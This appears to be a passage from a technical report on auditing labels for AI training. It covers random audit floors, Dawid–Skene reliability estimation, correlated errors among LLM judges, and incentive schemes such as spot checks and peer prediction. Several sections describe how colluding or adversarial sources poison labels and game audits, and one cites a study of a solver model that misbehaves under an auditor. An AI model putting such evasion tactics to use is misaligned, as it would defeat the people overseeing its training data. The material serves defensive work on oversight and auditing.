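| Highest predictions only, model estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
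| 10% random, model estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from those audits alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

Reserving 10% of the audits for random selection cost about 5% of the tax found and cut the bias of the model's estimate by more than half. Raising the random share to 40% reduced the tax found to $33.1 million but made the estimate from the random audits alone almost twice as precise. Adaptive bin sampling was nearly as precise as the 40% random share and found over $7 million more in tax.

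The most accurate estimate came from a biased method, the model with 10% random audits. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses because there is no guaranteed limit on the bias. An AI developer has more freedom and might reasonably prefer the model's estimate while its predictions are accurate, but would still need random audits to detect when they no longer are.

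The IRS has since cut its research sample from about 14,000 returns a year to about 4,000 as its resources declined, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). For tax year 2021, it drew 1,500 returns at random, so that every return had a chance of selection, and targeted the other 2,500 at returns likely to yield large adjustments. Officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate less certain. Estimates for small groups lose the most certainty. The old sample included more than 2,500 returns claiming a tax credit for low earners, while the new one has included fewer than 500 a year.

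Random selection also can't correct for errors the auditors miss. When the IRS adjusted for undetected errors, its estimate of individual underreporting for 2014–2016 rose by about 92%. A developer whose trusted reviewers consistently miss one kind of bad label will underestimate the error rate in its labels, however carefully it chooses the sample.

### Setting the random floor

A random floor is a minimum probability of being checked that applies to every label, however reliable its source has been. Ameur and colleagues add one to Neyman allocation, which sets each record's probability of being checked in proportion to its estimated standard deviation. The developer raises any probability below the floor to the floor, then adjusts the rest to fit the budget.

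The table shows what the developer would give up at different floors in the invented example if it used all its remaining checks on the eight careless sources. The last column gives the chance that the checks include at least one of the 40 deliberate errors.

| Floor | Checks on the other 92 sources | Checks on the eight suspects | Wrong labels found | Margin of error on the overall rate | Chance of finding a deliberate error |
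|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,000 | 600 | No valid estimate | 0% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 1,908 | 577 | ±4.1 points | 4% |
| 0.5% | 460 | 1,540 | 485 | ±1.8 points | 18% |
| 1% | 920 | 1,080 | 370 | ±1.3 points | 33% |
| 2% | 1,840 | 160 | 141 | ±1.1 points | 55% |

A floor of 0.5% loses about a fifth of the detections and gives a usable estimate. Raising the floor from 1% to 2% loses another 229 detections and narrows the margin by only 0.2 points. These losses assume that the developer's suspicions are correct. If the suspects were no worse than anyone else, the floor would lose no detections, and the random checks would help the developer discover the mistake.

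The developer can also choose the floor based on the smallest fault it wants to find. If a fault affects D labels, a floor of about 3/D gives a 95% chance of checking at least one of them, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule for clean records. If the fault affects 300 labels, a 1% floor will usually be enough to check at least one of them, wherever they are. The reviewer must still recognise the fault, and one example may look like an ordinary mistake.

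Like any fixed percentage, a floor per label gives small sources very few checks, so the developer may also want a minimum number per source. The floor also can't reliably catch small faults. A 95% chance of finding even one of the 40 deliberate errors would require a floor of about 7%, which would take more than three times the entire budget.

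## Comparing sources with one another and with a small trusted sample

Every audit takes a trusted reviewer's time, while a re-query needs only a second source. When several sources label the same items, their pattern of agreement can show how reliable each one is, even if nobody knows the right answers. This works when the sources make mistakes independently and most of them are honest. If they collude, or share blind spots as AI labelers do, the same calculations can rank the worst sources highest, and the developer needs some trusted labels to detect this.

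### Reliability without an answer key

Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right with probability c. The probability that the majority is right is

c³ + 3c²(1 − c).

If three raters independently choose between two answers, and each is right with probability c, the majority is right about 90% of the time when c is 80%, but only about 35% when c is 40%. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that adding raters pushes the majority's accuracy towards 100% if c is above one half, and towards zero if it is below.

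Majority vote gives every rater the same weight. If the developer knew each rater's accuracy c, the best weight for that rater's vote would be ln(c/(1 − c)), as Kühne and Böhm explain in *Protecting the Dawid-Skene Algorithm against Low-Competence Raters and Collusion Attacks*. A rater who guesses gets a weight of zero, while raters who are right 70%, 80% and 95% of the time get 0.85, 1.39 and 2.94. The 95% rater should therefore win even when the 70% and 80% raters both disagree with that rater.

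The developer doesn't usually know these accuracies. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them together with the answers, which they developed for combining doctors' opinions. It alternates between two estimates:

1. Take the majority answer to each item as a first guess.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by comparing their answers with the current guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item, giving more weight to raters who look accurate.
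4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing. An answer with a 64% probability counts as 0.64 of a right answer.

The full model estimates a separate accuracy for each true answer, so it can detect a rater who calls everything harmful. This example uses a single accuracy per rater. Raters A, B and C are right 95%, 80% and 70% of the time, and they label the same 1,000 items, half of which are truly "yes". On average, all three agree on 535 items, A is outvoted on 85, B on 145 and C on 235.

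| Round | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | Estimated chance that B and C are right when they outvote A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority vote) | 91.5% | 85.5% | 76.5% | 64% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 83.1% | 72.2% | 56% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 82.4% | 71.2% | 52% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 82.1% | 70.9% | 49.8% |
| Final | 95% | 80% | 70% | 33% |

By the fourth round, the method chooses A's answer over the one given by the other two. Its final answers are 95% accurate, compared with 92.1% for majority vote.

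The agreement rates show where this information comes from. If two raters err independently and agree on a share a of the items, then

2a − 1 = (2c₁ − 1)(2c₂ − 1),

where c₁ and c₂ are their accuracies. Here A and B agree on 77% of items, A and C on 68%, and B and C on 62%. Combining the three equations gives

(2c_A − 1)² = 0.54 × 0.36/0.24 = 0.81,

so A's accuracy is either 95% or 5%. The data fit equally well if the three raters are right 5%, 20% and 30% of the time. The method has to assume that most raters are better than chance, and starting from the majority vote builds this assumption in.

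When the assumption is false, the method magnifies the error. In simulations by Kühne and Böhm, the method did better than majority vote when raters averaged above 50% accuracy and worse when they averaged below it, because it gave the most weight to the worst raters. Pools that average below 50% seem to be rare, but they cite a 2013 study in which workers averaged 56% across eight yes-or-no tasks and only 35% on one of them.

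### How collusion defeats the method

Suppose B and C are two accounts run by one person, who is right 70% of the time and submits every answer twice. B and C agree on everything, and each agrees with A on 68% of items. The equations then give an estimated accuracy of 100% for both accounts and 68% for A. The method assumes that the raters err independently, so it treats perfect agreement as perfect accuracy.

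Kühne and Böhm simulated a larger attack, in which the colluders in a pool of 50 raters gave one fixed answer to 30% of the items. The attack succeeded once colluders made up about 40% of the pool if honest raters labeled every item, or about 20% if they labeled few. The errors also spread to items that no colluder had labeled, because the method misjudged honest raters who had labeled some of the same items as the colluders. Turning a random 5% of items into gold questions cut the colluders' inflated scores almost to their true level. Paying raters for agreement would give them a reason to collude in this way.

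Scoring raters against the majority can also hide a decline in the whole pool's accuracy. If four of ten raters answer correctly and six give the same wrong answer, the raters appear to be 60% accurate instead of 40%. Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdEval*, prove that on yes-or-no questions this method never underestimates average accuracy.

Their remedy is to use more gold questions as the estimated share of bad workers rises. In a live test on Mechanical Turk, they told 20% of workers to give bad answers in the first nine rounds and 50% in the last seven. The system raised the share of gold questions from zero to about 70%. In a simulation with recorded answers, it reduced the error in its estimates of worker reliability by 59% compared with keeping gold questions at a constant 30%. Starting from zero is risky because if 80% of the workers had begun colluding at once, they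 would have looked 80% accurate, and the system might never have added any gold questions.

### Why cross-checking can't identify an honest minority

Suppose that out of 100 raters, 40 are honest, 40 collude and 20 guess. The colluders secretly agree on a way to shuffle the items. They rate item 2 as an honest rater would rate item 1, and so on, and they imitate the honest raters' usual rate of small disagreements. The two groups are then equally consistent. If they swapped roles, the developer's data would have exactly the same statistical pattern, so any rule that picks the honest group in one case would pick the colluders in the other.

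More labels from the same raters wouldn't help, because the honest and colluding groups would still look alike. Honest raters are safe from this attack only if they make up more than half the pool, since no rival group can then be as large. This is the worst case, and careless colluders may still reveal themselves.

The developer can still narrow down the possibilities. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, show that for many statistical problems an algorithm can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right, even when most of the data are bad. The number of verified data points needed to choose among m candidates grows only with the logarithm of m. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) applies a similar approach to training a classifier from crowd labels. It assumes that an adversary can corrupt the labels but not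 the items, since the developer often chooses the items.

### A few trusted ratings can be enough

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, worked out how many trusted ratings a developer needs when it wants to select the best items from a large collection. The result depends on three numbers:

- α is the share of raters who are reliable. It can be below one half.
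- β is the share of items the developer wants to keep, such as the best 50%.
- ε is the loss of quality it will accept. On a scale from 0 to 1, the selected items may average at most ε worse than the truly best ones.

Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are better, so if they make up at least a share α of all raters, they form a cluster of at least that size. At most 1/α separate clusters can be that large. If a quarter of the raters are reliable, for example, the developer has at most four clusters to choose from. A trusted reviewer rates a few random items, and the developer picks the cluster that best matches those ratings.

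Finding the clusters is harder, because each rater sees only a few items and two raters may have none in common. The algorithm arranges the ratings in a grid with one row per rater and one column per item. Most cells are empty, but if they were filled in, the reliable raters' rows would look nearly alike. The algorithm therefore searches for a completed grid that fits the known ratings and has only a few distinct patterns. It then scores every row against the reviewer's ratings, averages the best-matching share α of rows, and uses that average to choose the items.

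The reviewer needs on the order of 1/(βε²) ratings, ignoring logarithmic factors. As with any average, halving ε takes four times as many ratings. A smaller β also requires more ratings, because only a share β of randomly chosen items falls in any cluster's selection. The number of raters doesn't appear in the formula because the reviewer compares a few large clusters rather than each rater, and even ten thousand raters form at most four clusters that each contain a quarter of them.

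Each rater's work is of order 1/(βα³ε⁴), which grows much faster. The table gives the values of both formulas when the developer wants to keep the best half of the items.

| Reliable share, α | Accepted loss, ε | Reviewer's work, 1/(βε²) | Work per rater, 1/(βα³ε⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 200 | 160,000 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 200 | 1,280,000 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 200 | 27,000 |

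The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these figures show how the work grows but not how many ratings to buy. They still suggest that 1,000 labels from each source are too few to achieve the guarantee. The work per rater also rises in proportion to the number of items per rater. Steinhardt and colleagues say their figure for raters is probably higher than necessary, but they show that the reviewer's share of the work is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β.

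The theorem holds even if unreliable raters collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. It requires reliable raters to err independently and to rank items roughly as the reviewer would. The reviewer should also rate items after everyone else, so that adversaries can't adapt to the trusted ratings.

Even with unlimited ratings, the method would do little against the two adversarial sources in the invented example, because they agree with honest sources on nearly everything and so would fall inside the honest cluster. Their 40 deliberate errors are 0.04% of all labels, far too few to affect the average quality that the theorem guarantees.

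### Which items to send to an expert

Comparisons can also help a developer choose which labels to audit. In the invented example, suppose every label is a choice between two answers, and an AI labeler that is right 90% of the time relabels all 100,000 items. If its errors are independent of the sources' errors, it will disagree with about 6,340 of the wrong labels and 9,300 of the right ones. Auditing 2,000 of these disagreements would find about 810 wrong labels, compared with 141 from 2,000 random audits. It would also have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the deliberate errors.

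At less than a cent per AI label, this would add under $1,000 to the cost. But the AI labeler would agree with about 700 of the wrong labels, and auditing only the disagreements would never find them. An adversary could also query the same AI model first and lie only where the model is wrong.

Disagreement can also guide how many people to ask. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, studied 250,000 answers from a Microsoft labeling platform. The items varied widely in difficulty. Good and bad workers did about equally well on easy items, but good workers did much better on hard ones. Their algorithm keeps asking workers until the answer is clear and gives better workers more weight as an item starts to look hard. Abraham and colleagues counted the majority answer as correct, so we can't tell from their data how often the majority was wrong. *Optimizing Resources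 for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) uses a similar rule, consulting the highest-ranked remaining expert until confidence in the combined label reaches a threshold.

These methods all focus on disputed items, which is right only if the pool is reliable. A formula from Kühne and Böhm gives the chance that the majority of five independent raters is wrong:

| Vote | Raters right 80% of the time | Raters right 60% of the time | Raters right 40% of the time |
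|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 to 1 | 1.5% | 23% | 77% |
| 5 to 0 | 0.1% | 12% | 88% |

When a pool of raters is bad, their unanimous answers are the most likely to be wrong. Kühne and Böhm therefore had experts label the items with the most agreement and added those answers to the Dawid–Skene calculation. When raters averaged below about 55% accuracy, this worked at least as well as choosing random or disputed items, and sometimes much better. Above 55%, expert answers made little difference however the items were chosen. In one run with raters who averaged 40% accuracy, the results barely changed until the 63rd expert answer, which reversed almost every label.

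High agreement is also a sign of collusion. In a simulation where honest raters each labeled only about 2.6% of items, auditing the 10% of items with the most agreement eliminated the colluders' advantage, however many colluders there were. Auditing the most disputed items helped little unless audits covered nearly every item. When honest raters each labeled 40% of items, random audits worked best. A developer unsure about its pool of raters could divide its audits among disputed, unanimous and random items.

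Some disputes aren't worth an expert's time. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates two reasons an AI judge may be uncertain. The judge may not know enough, which expert labels can fix, or experts may disagree among themselves, in which case more labels won't help. On a dataset of real human disagreements, targeting the first kind of uncertainty removed 83% more error than targeting total uncertainty with the same number of expert labels. However, choosing the items with the fewest labels worked equally well, so a developer may not need the more elaborate model.

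*Collaborative Adaptive Labeling with Imperfect Labelers and Selective Expert Escalation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the choice between cheap and expert labels as a single budgeting problem. Each item can receive several cheap labels, from crowd workers or AI judges, and an expert label if they conflict. Escalation has to come early enough to catch wrong labels, but not so early that it wastes expert time. The paper's estimator combines both kinds of label and corrects for the selective use of experts. Under mild conditions, it approaches the true value as data accumulate. Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg (2026) use a Bayesian model for a similar purpose in *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels*.

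### AI labelers share their mistakes

AI labelers are cheap enough to query many times, but their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

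The design effect, which discounts checks that resemble one another, applies to labelers too. If n labelers have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, or effective votes. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many labelers the developer adds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models provided about 2.2 effective votes, and no number of similar models could provide more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time.

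The models' 319 unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time, so escalating only disputed items would have missed about 29 errors. Dawid–Skene and other weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Kohli's dataset is unusually contentious, and the "right" answer is the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors are debatable. But the panel also had only about two effective votes on a more ordinary test of preference judgments.

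In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on the same 400 preference pairs. The panels included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three frontier models from different companies.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three frontier models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
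| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All six frontier models and the five open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing models from different companies didn't make their errors independent. Weaker models added independent information because they made different mistakes, but the most accurate panel on this dataset had the fewest effective votes. On a second dataset, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best. Using slightly different versions of the same model helps even less. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model with different random seeds, and the second judge added only 0.11 effective votes.

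A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built in a different way, so passing items from one to the other gained little. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses a similar problem in using a cheap AI judge to monitor a system for changes in quality. Its method gives every item at least a minimum probability of going to a stronger judge, and raises that probability as evidence of a change builds up. The cheap judge's scores don't trigger the escalation, because that judge can't detect these changes.

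The developer can use a small trusted sample to measure these shared errors. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that such a sample is usually better used to correct every judge's scores than to select the most accurate judges. Hossain and colleagues used 100 trusted examples to choose between majority vote and more specialised rules. On eight new datasets, their method selected majority vote every time, so the sample was more a safeguard than a source of extra accuracy.

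### Five votes on one item or one vote on five

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VSTRESS*, simulated a verifier that wrongly reversed some of its verdicts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the verifier's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so guessing scores 0.5. With 35% of verdicts reversed, taking the majority of five verdicts raised balanced accuracy from 0.658 to 0.774. With 65% reversed, it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.359 to 0.236. Condorcet's formula predicts nearly the same results, about 0.765 and 0.235.

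Those simulated errors were independent. Hu and colleagues then made the verifier copy its first verdict some of the time, while keeping the error rate near 35%. The gain from five votes fell from 0.110 with no copying to 0.060 when the verifier copied half the time, and to zero when it always copied. The pattern was similar in recorded verdicts from real verifiers, where five calls reached 0.80 when the verifiers shared few errors and 0.72 when they had a common cause of error.

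The team also compared three ways to spend about 5,120 calls on feedback for training a model:

| Policy | Items checked | Calls per item | Balanced accuracy | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check more items once | 5,120 | 1 | 0.605 | 0.583 |
| Check fewer items five times | 1,024 | 5 | 0.638 | 0.615 |
| Adaptive | 1,497 | 3.4 | 0.654 | 0.642 |

The adaptive policy uses a trusted sample to estimate how much each remaining verifier would add to the verdicts already collected, then divides that estimate by the verifier's cost. It stops when the answer is clear or no remaining verifier seems worth paying for.

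Checking a fifth as many items, but checking each one repeatedly, produced a better model. The amount of training was similar, with between 4,600 and 4,900 updates under each policy. The result depends on the verifier being so poor that a single verdict was only slightly better than a guess. If a verifier errs 5% of the time, repeating its checks can raise the accuracy of its verdicts by at most five percentage points, and the developer would probably do better to check more items.

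## Checking sources that change their behaviour to avoid being caught

The calculations so far mostly assume that checks don't change a source's error rate. But a rater who expects audits may take more care, cheat only where audits are rare, or learn to predict them. The developer therefore has to consider both the errors its checks will find and how the checks will change sources' behaviour.

### When honesty pays

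Suppose a source gains an amount g by cheating, and the developer catches it with probability π. If caught, the source loses the gain and a further amount L. Cheating is then worth (1 − π)g − πL on average, compared with zero for honest work. Honesty pays when

π(g + L) ≥ g, or equivalently π ≥ g/(g + L).

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment.

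A contractor might earn $1 for each choice between two answers. Choosing carefully takes effort the contractor values at 40 cents, and guessing takes none, so g is 40 cents. If the only penalty is losing the pay for that label, a contractor caught guessing ends up 60 cents worse off than an honest one, so L is 60 cents and π must be at least 40%. Half of all guesses are right, and an audit exposes only the wrong ones, so the developer would have to audit 80% of labels. If the developer could also fine the contractor $19, π could fall to 2% and the audit rate to 4%.

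Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, point out that harsh punishments could motivate effort with very few checks, but that in most real applications pay can't go below zero. The developer can still put more at stake by paying in arrears. In the invented example, 2,000 checks on 100,000 labels give an audit rate of 2%. Guesses are wrong 50% of the time and careful labels 5% of the time, so guessing a label adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of failing an audit. If guessing saves 40 cents of effort per label, each failure must cost the source about $44 to outweigh the saving. A careful source would also lose about $44 per 1,000 labels, because it would fail about one audit in that time, and the developer might have to raise its pay to keep it.

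A threshold can deter guessing at a lower cost to careful sources. Suppose the developer withholds a source's full $1,000 until it has audited 20 labels, and pays nothing if four or more are wrong. A source that guesses on 10% of its labels saves $40 of effort, but its chance of losing the $1,000 rises from 1.6% to 11.6%, which costs it $100 on average. Guessing at any other rate also costs the source more than it saves. Careful sources lose an average of $16 instead of $44, but the loss falls entirely on the 1.6% who fail the audit by bad luck and get nothing for honest work.

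### A public rule and secret checks

A developer that decides each time whether to audit has little reason to keep auditing once all the sources are honest, because the audits cost money and find nothing. Sources that expect the audits to stop will start cheating again.

Agarwal and colleagues analyse this problem with two AI models, a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that may check it. When neither can commit in advance, the only equilibrium is one in which both act partly at random. The solver behaves well with probability

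(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm),

and the auditor checks with probability

(solver's gain from misbehaving) / (gap between the solver's reward and punishment).

The solver's punishment appears only in the second formula. If a catch is worth $10, an audit costs $2 and false alarms cost nothing, the solver behaves well 80% of the time, however severe the punishment. The only effect of doubling the gap between reward and punishment is to halve the number of audits. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting both models' rewards during training. On programming problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, their method produced 52% fewer hallucinated answers than the best alternatives they tried.

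A developer that audits human raters has a simpler remedy, which is to announce an audit rate and keep to it even when the audits find nothing.

The developer should make the audit rate public but choose which labels to audit unpredictably. If a source knows that every fiftieth label is audited, it can take care with that one and guess on the other 49. If the developer promises exactly 20 audits per 1,000 labels and reports each result immediately, the source can stop taking care after the twentieth. Drawing the sample after the source has delivered the whole batch avoids both problems. Gold questions can't be chosen afterwards, because they have to be in the batch when the source labels it.

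### Making every lie equally unattractive

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a more general problem in which people report something about themselves and are paid based on what they report. In one example, an applicant hides savings to qualify for a benefit. For an AI developer, the report could be a rater's claim to hold a law degree or to have spent three hours on a task.

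Let pay(k) be the payment for report k, pen(k) the penalty if an audit shows the report to be false, and p(k) the share of such reports that the authority audits. A lie is then worth pay(k) − p(k) × pen(k) on average. To hold that value at some level u, the authority sets

p(k) = (pay(k) − u)/pen(k).

Anyone who can earn more than u honestly will tell the truth. The table uses payments and penalties from one of their simulations and sets u to 1, the payment for an honest low report. The last column shows the audit rates if the authority can only take back the payment.

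| Report | Payment | Penalty | Audit rate | Audit rate if the penalty equals the payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Middle | 2 | 3.5 | 29% | 50% |
| High | 3 | 4.5 | 44% | 67% |

These rates make the two profitable lies, a false high report and a false middle one, worth the same to a liar. If the false high report were worth more, every liar would choose it, and the authority could safely move some audits from middle reports to high ones.

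The rates in the table leave people with the lowest type indifferent between lying and honesty, so the authority should set its rates slightly higher. Small differences around this point can have large effects. In another of Das and colleagues' examples, half the population can honestly claim 1 and half can claim 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. Everyone makes a high claim if the authority audits just under 25% of them, but auditing just over 25% makes everyone honest and raises the authority's payoff from about 0.25 to nearly 1.9.

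A budget can be too small to prevent lying. If everyone makes the highest claim, the authority has to spread its audits over the whole population. A person who could honestly make the second-highest claim will then lie too, unless the share of people audited exceeds

(highest payment − second-highest payment) / (penalty for a false highest claim).

In the table's first set of penalties, this is 1/4.5, or 22%. With any smaller budget, everyone lying is an equilibrium under any rule, and the authority does best by spending every audit on the highest claims. A developer that could audit only 2% of claims would need a penalty more than 50 times the difference in pay.

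Das and colleagues also prove that, when each audit has a fixed cost, the authority gains no advantage by waiting to see how many people make each claim before setting its audit rates. Whatever rates it ends up using, announcing them at the start would have produced the same behaviour. The rates still depend on what each person claims, but not on how many others claim the same thing.

The proof assumes that penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms, and that the population is so large that no individual can affect the totals. A contracting firm that supplies a third of the labels can affect them. The model also assumes that an audit always exposes a lie, whereas reviewers miss some bad labels. Das and colleagues leave small populations and unreliable audits as open problems. A more basic difference is that most raters earn the same whichever answer they choose. They cheat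 to save effort, so no particular answer is the profitable lie.

### When the source wants to do harm

The deterrence condition is hardest to meet when the gain comes from outside the contract. Suppose a competitor offers one of the adversarial sources $10,000 for its 20 deliberate errors, and the source has $1,000 of pay at stake. To deter it, the developer must catch it with a probability of at least 10,000/11,000, or about 91%. Twenty random audits with a threshold of four errors flag it less than 5% of the time.

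The calculation also assumes that catching the source cancels its gain, which is true only if the developer removes the bad labels before training on them. If the developer catches the source after training, the competitor has already received the benefit it paid for. The condition then becomes πL ≥ g, so even certain detection won't deter the source when g exceeds L. Audits of sensitive subjects should therefore come before training.

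L can also be close to zero. The banned Scale workers who returned through a VPN lost little more than an account.

Equalising still helps against a source that weighs its chances. Such a source will prefer to lie on the subject where the gain is largest relative to the risk of detection, so the developer should audit more often where lies are worth more. If L is $100, a lie worth $100 calls for a 50% chance of detection, and a lie worth $10 calls for only 9%. The developer has to guess these values, which is another reason to keep a minimum rate of random audits on subjects that seem unimportant.

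### Paying sources to agree with one another

Audits need a trusted reviewer. Peer prediction is meant to motivate honesty without one, by paying each source according to how its answers compare with those of other sources. In the simplest version, two raters label the same item and earn a reward if their labels match. If everyone else is working honestly, a rater who does the same has the best chance of matching them.

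However, raters who all choose the first answer every time will also match, without doing any work. Later versions remove this incentive by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, so these raters score 1 − 1 = 0. Careful raters who are each right 80% of the time on balanced two-option items agree on 68% of them. Chance would produce 50%, so they score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that this repair isn't enough if raters can easily see some feature that they all agree on. Students who grade essays, for example, can see length and formatting at a glance. If every AI rater picks the longer answer, and the longer answer appears first half the time, they agree on 100% of items and score 0.50, almost three times the score for careful work, with no effort. Gao and colleagues also proved that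 for any scheme that uses only the raters' reports, without prior knowledge of how those reports are distributed, there are situations in which all raters would do better by reporting the easily seen feature.

Some designs compare raters with a trusted reviewer on some items and use peer prediction, which compares raters with one another, on the rest. Gao and colleagues compared these designs with plain spot checks, which reward agreement with the reviewer on audited items and pay a constant amount for everything else. Peer prediction increased the number of audits, although they had expected its extra information to reduce it.

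In the example above, suppose each point of score is worth $1, careful work costs 5 cents per item, and the developer audits a fraction p of items. On audited items, careful raters score 0.30 above chance and raters who pick the longer answer score zero. With plain spot checks, careful work pays if 0.30p is at least 0.05, so the developer needs to audit 17% of items. Under the combined scheme, each rater earns 0.30p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.05 per item if all work carefully, and 0.50(1 − p) if all pick the longer answer. Careful work is better for the group only when p reaches about 60%. Until p reaches 69%, a rater who works carefully while everyone else picks the longer answer earns less than by joining them.

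Plain spot checks avoid the problem because a rater's pay doesn't depend on what other raters do. Honest work is then the best choice even for a rater who expects everyone else to cheat. *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023), a survey of systems in which students create and evaluate course material, cites a 2019 paper by the same three authors as showing that even random spot checks can make reviewers more diligent. Peer-grading software already uses spot checks. In *Mechanical TA 2* (2021), teaching assistants regrade a random selection of assignments and then mark the students' reviews of them on a ten-point scale.

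### Auditing some answers more than others

Gao and colleagues audited every report with the same probability. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019), Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown found that the developer can do fewer audits by making the probability depend on the reported grade.

Suppose 80% of assignments deserve a pass, and both students and teaching assistants judge each assignment correctly 90% of the time. A student earns a reward of 1 for matching the assistant on an audited assignment and nothing otherwise. The effort of grading carefully is equivalent to losing 0.04 of reward. Since the assistant passes 74% of assignments, a lazy student will be tempted to pass everything. The table compares a uniform audit rate of 50% with the rates from Zarkoob and colleagues' formulas, which are about 10% for reported passes and 29% for reported fails.

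| Student's strategy | Average earnings, 50% audit rate | Average earnings, 10% for passes and 29% for fails |
|---|---|---|
| Always report a pass | 0.37 | 0.075 |
| Always report a fail | 0.13 | 0.075 |
| Grade carefully and report honestly | 0.37 | 0.075 |

The uniform rate has to be 50% because the lazy pass is so attractive. Students earn rewards only through audits, so auditing fewer passes makes the lazy pass less attractive. The new rates make all three strategies equally rewarding, and slightly higher rates make honesty the best strategy. If three students grade each assignment, the assistant has to grade only 18% of assignments instead of 50%.

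When a reported fail leads the assistant to grade an assignment, the optimal rule sometimes ignores that grade and doesn't reward the students who passed the assignment. Rewarding them every time would again tempt students to pass work without checking it. The saving in the assistant's grading shrinks as more students grade each assignment, because at least one of them is more likely to report a fail. With ten students, the assistant grades 23% of assignments.

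A developer could use the same idea for safety labels, auditing "harmful" labels more often if they are rare. This would help against lazy raters but could make sabotage easier, because a source that wants to pass harmful text as safe would be using the label that is audited less often. The method also requires the developer to know how common each answer is and how accurate careful raters are.

### When comparing raters does save audits

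Zhang and Schoenebeck reached the opposite conclusion from Gao and colleagues. In their simulations, peer prediction motivated raters about as well as spot checks on 20% of tasks, provided the raters were already working fairly hard. Xu and colleagues set out to explain the contradiction. Their measure, spot check equivalence, is the share of tasks a developer would have to audit to match a scheme's result using spot checks alone. A score of 0 means the scheme is no better than random pay, and a score of 1 means it is as good as auditing every task.

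The two sides asked different questions. Gao and colleagues gave raters a choice between full effort and none, and asked how many audits would prevent the whole group from agreeing to make no effort. They treated rewards as free, which is reasonable for course marks. Zhang and Schoenebeck let raters vary their effort gradually, and asked how much money it takes to keep one rater from slacking while the others work. Xu and colleagues similarly assumed that raters report what they see, and looked for the cheapest way to motivate effort when pay can't be negative.

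The answer to this second question depends on how clearly a rater's score reflects extra effort. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two raters who compete for a single prize. Each rater's quality varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1, and imperfect checking adds noise with a standard deviation of σ. The prize needed to motivate a given effort is then proportional to √(σ² + 1), unless that prize would be too small to make working worthwhile. Reducing σ from 2 to 1 cuts the prize by 37%. Comparing raters with each other can reduce this noise without any audits.

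Peer prediction can therefore reduce the number of audits needed when most raters work independently and the developer is worried about raters gradually putting in less effort. It is a poor substitute for audits when raters can coordinate or all rely on the same chatbot.

### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train AI models. Several models answer the same question. To score one model's answer, a separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of other models' answers with and without seeing the answer being scored. The score is the total increase in log probability from seeing it. The idea is that honest, informative answers help the expert predict the other answers, while deceptive ones mislead it.

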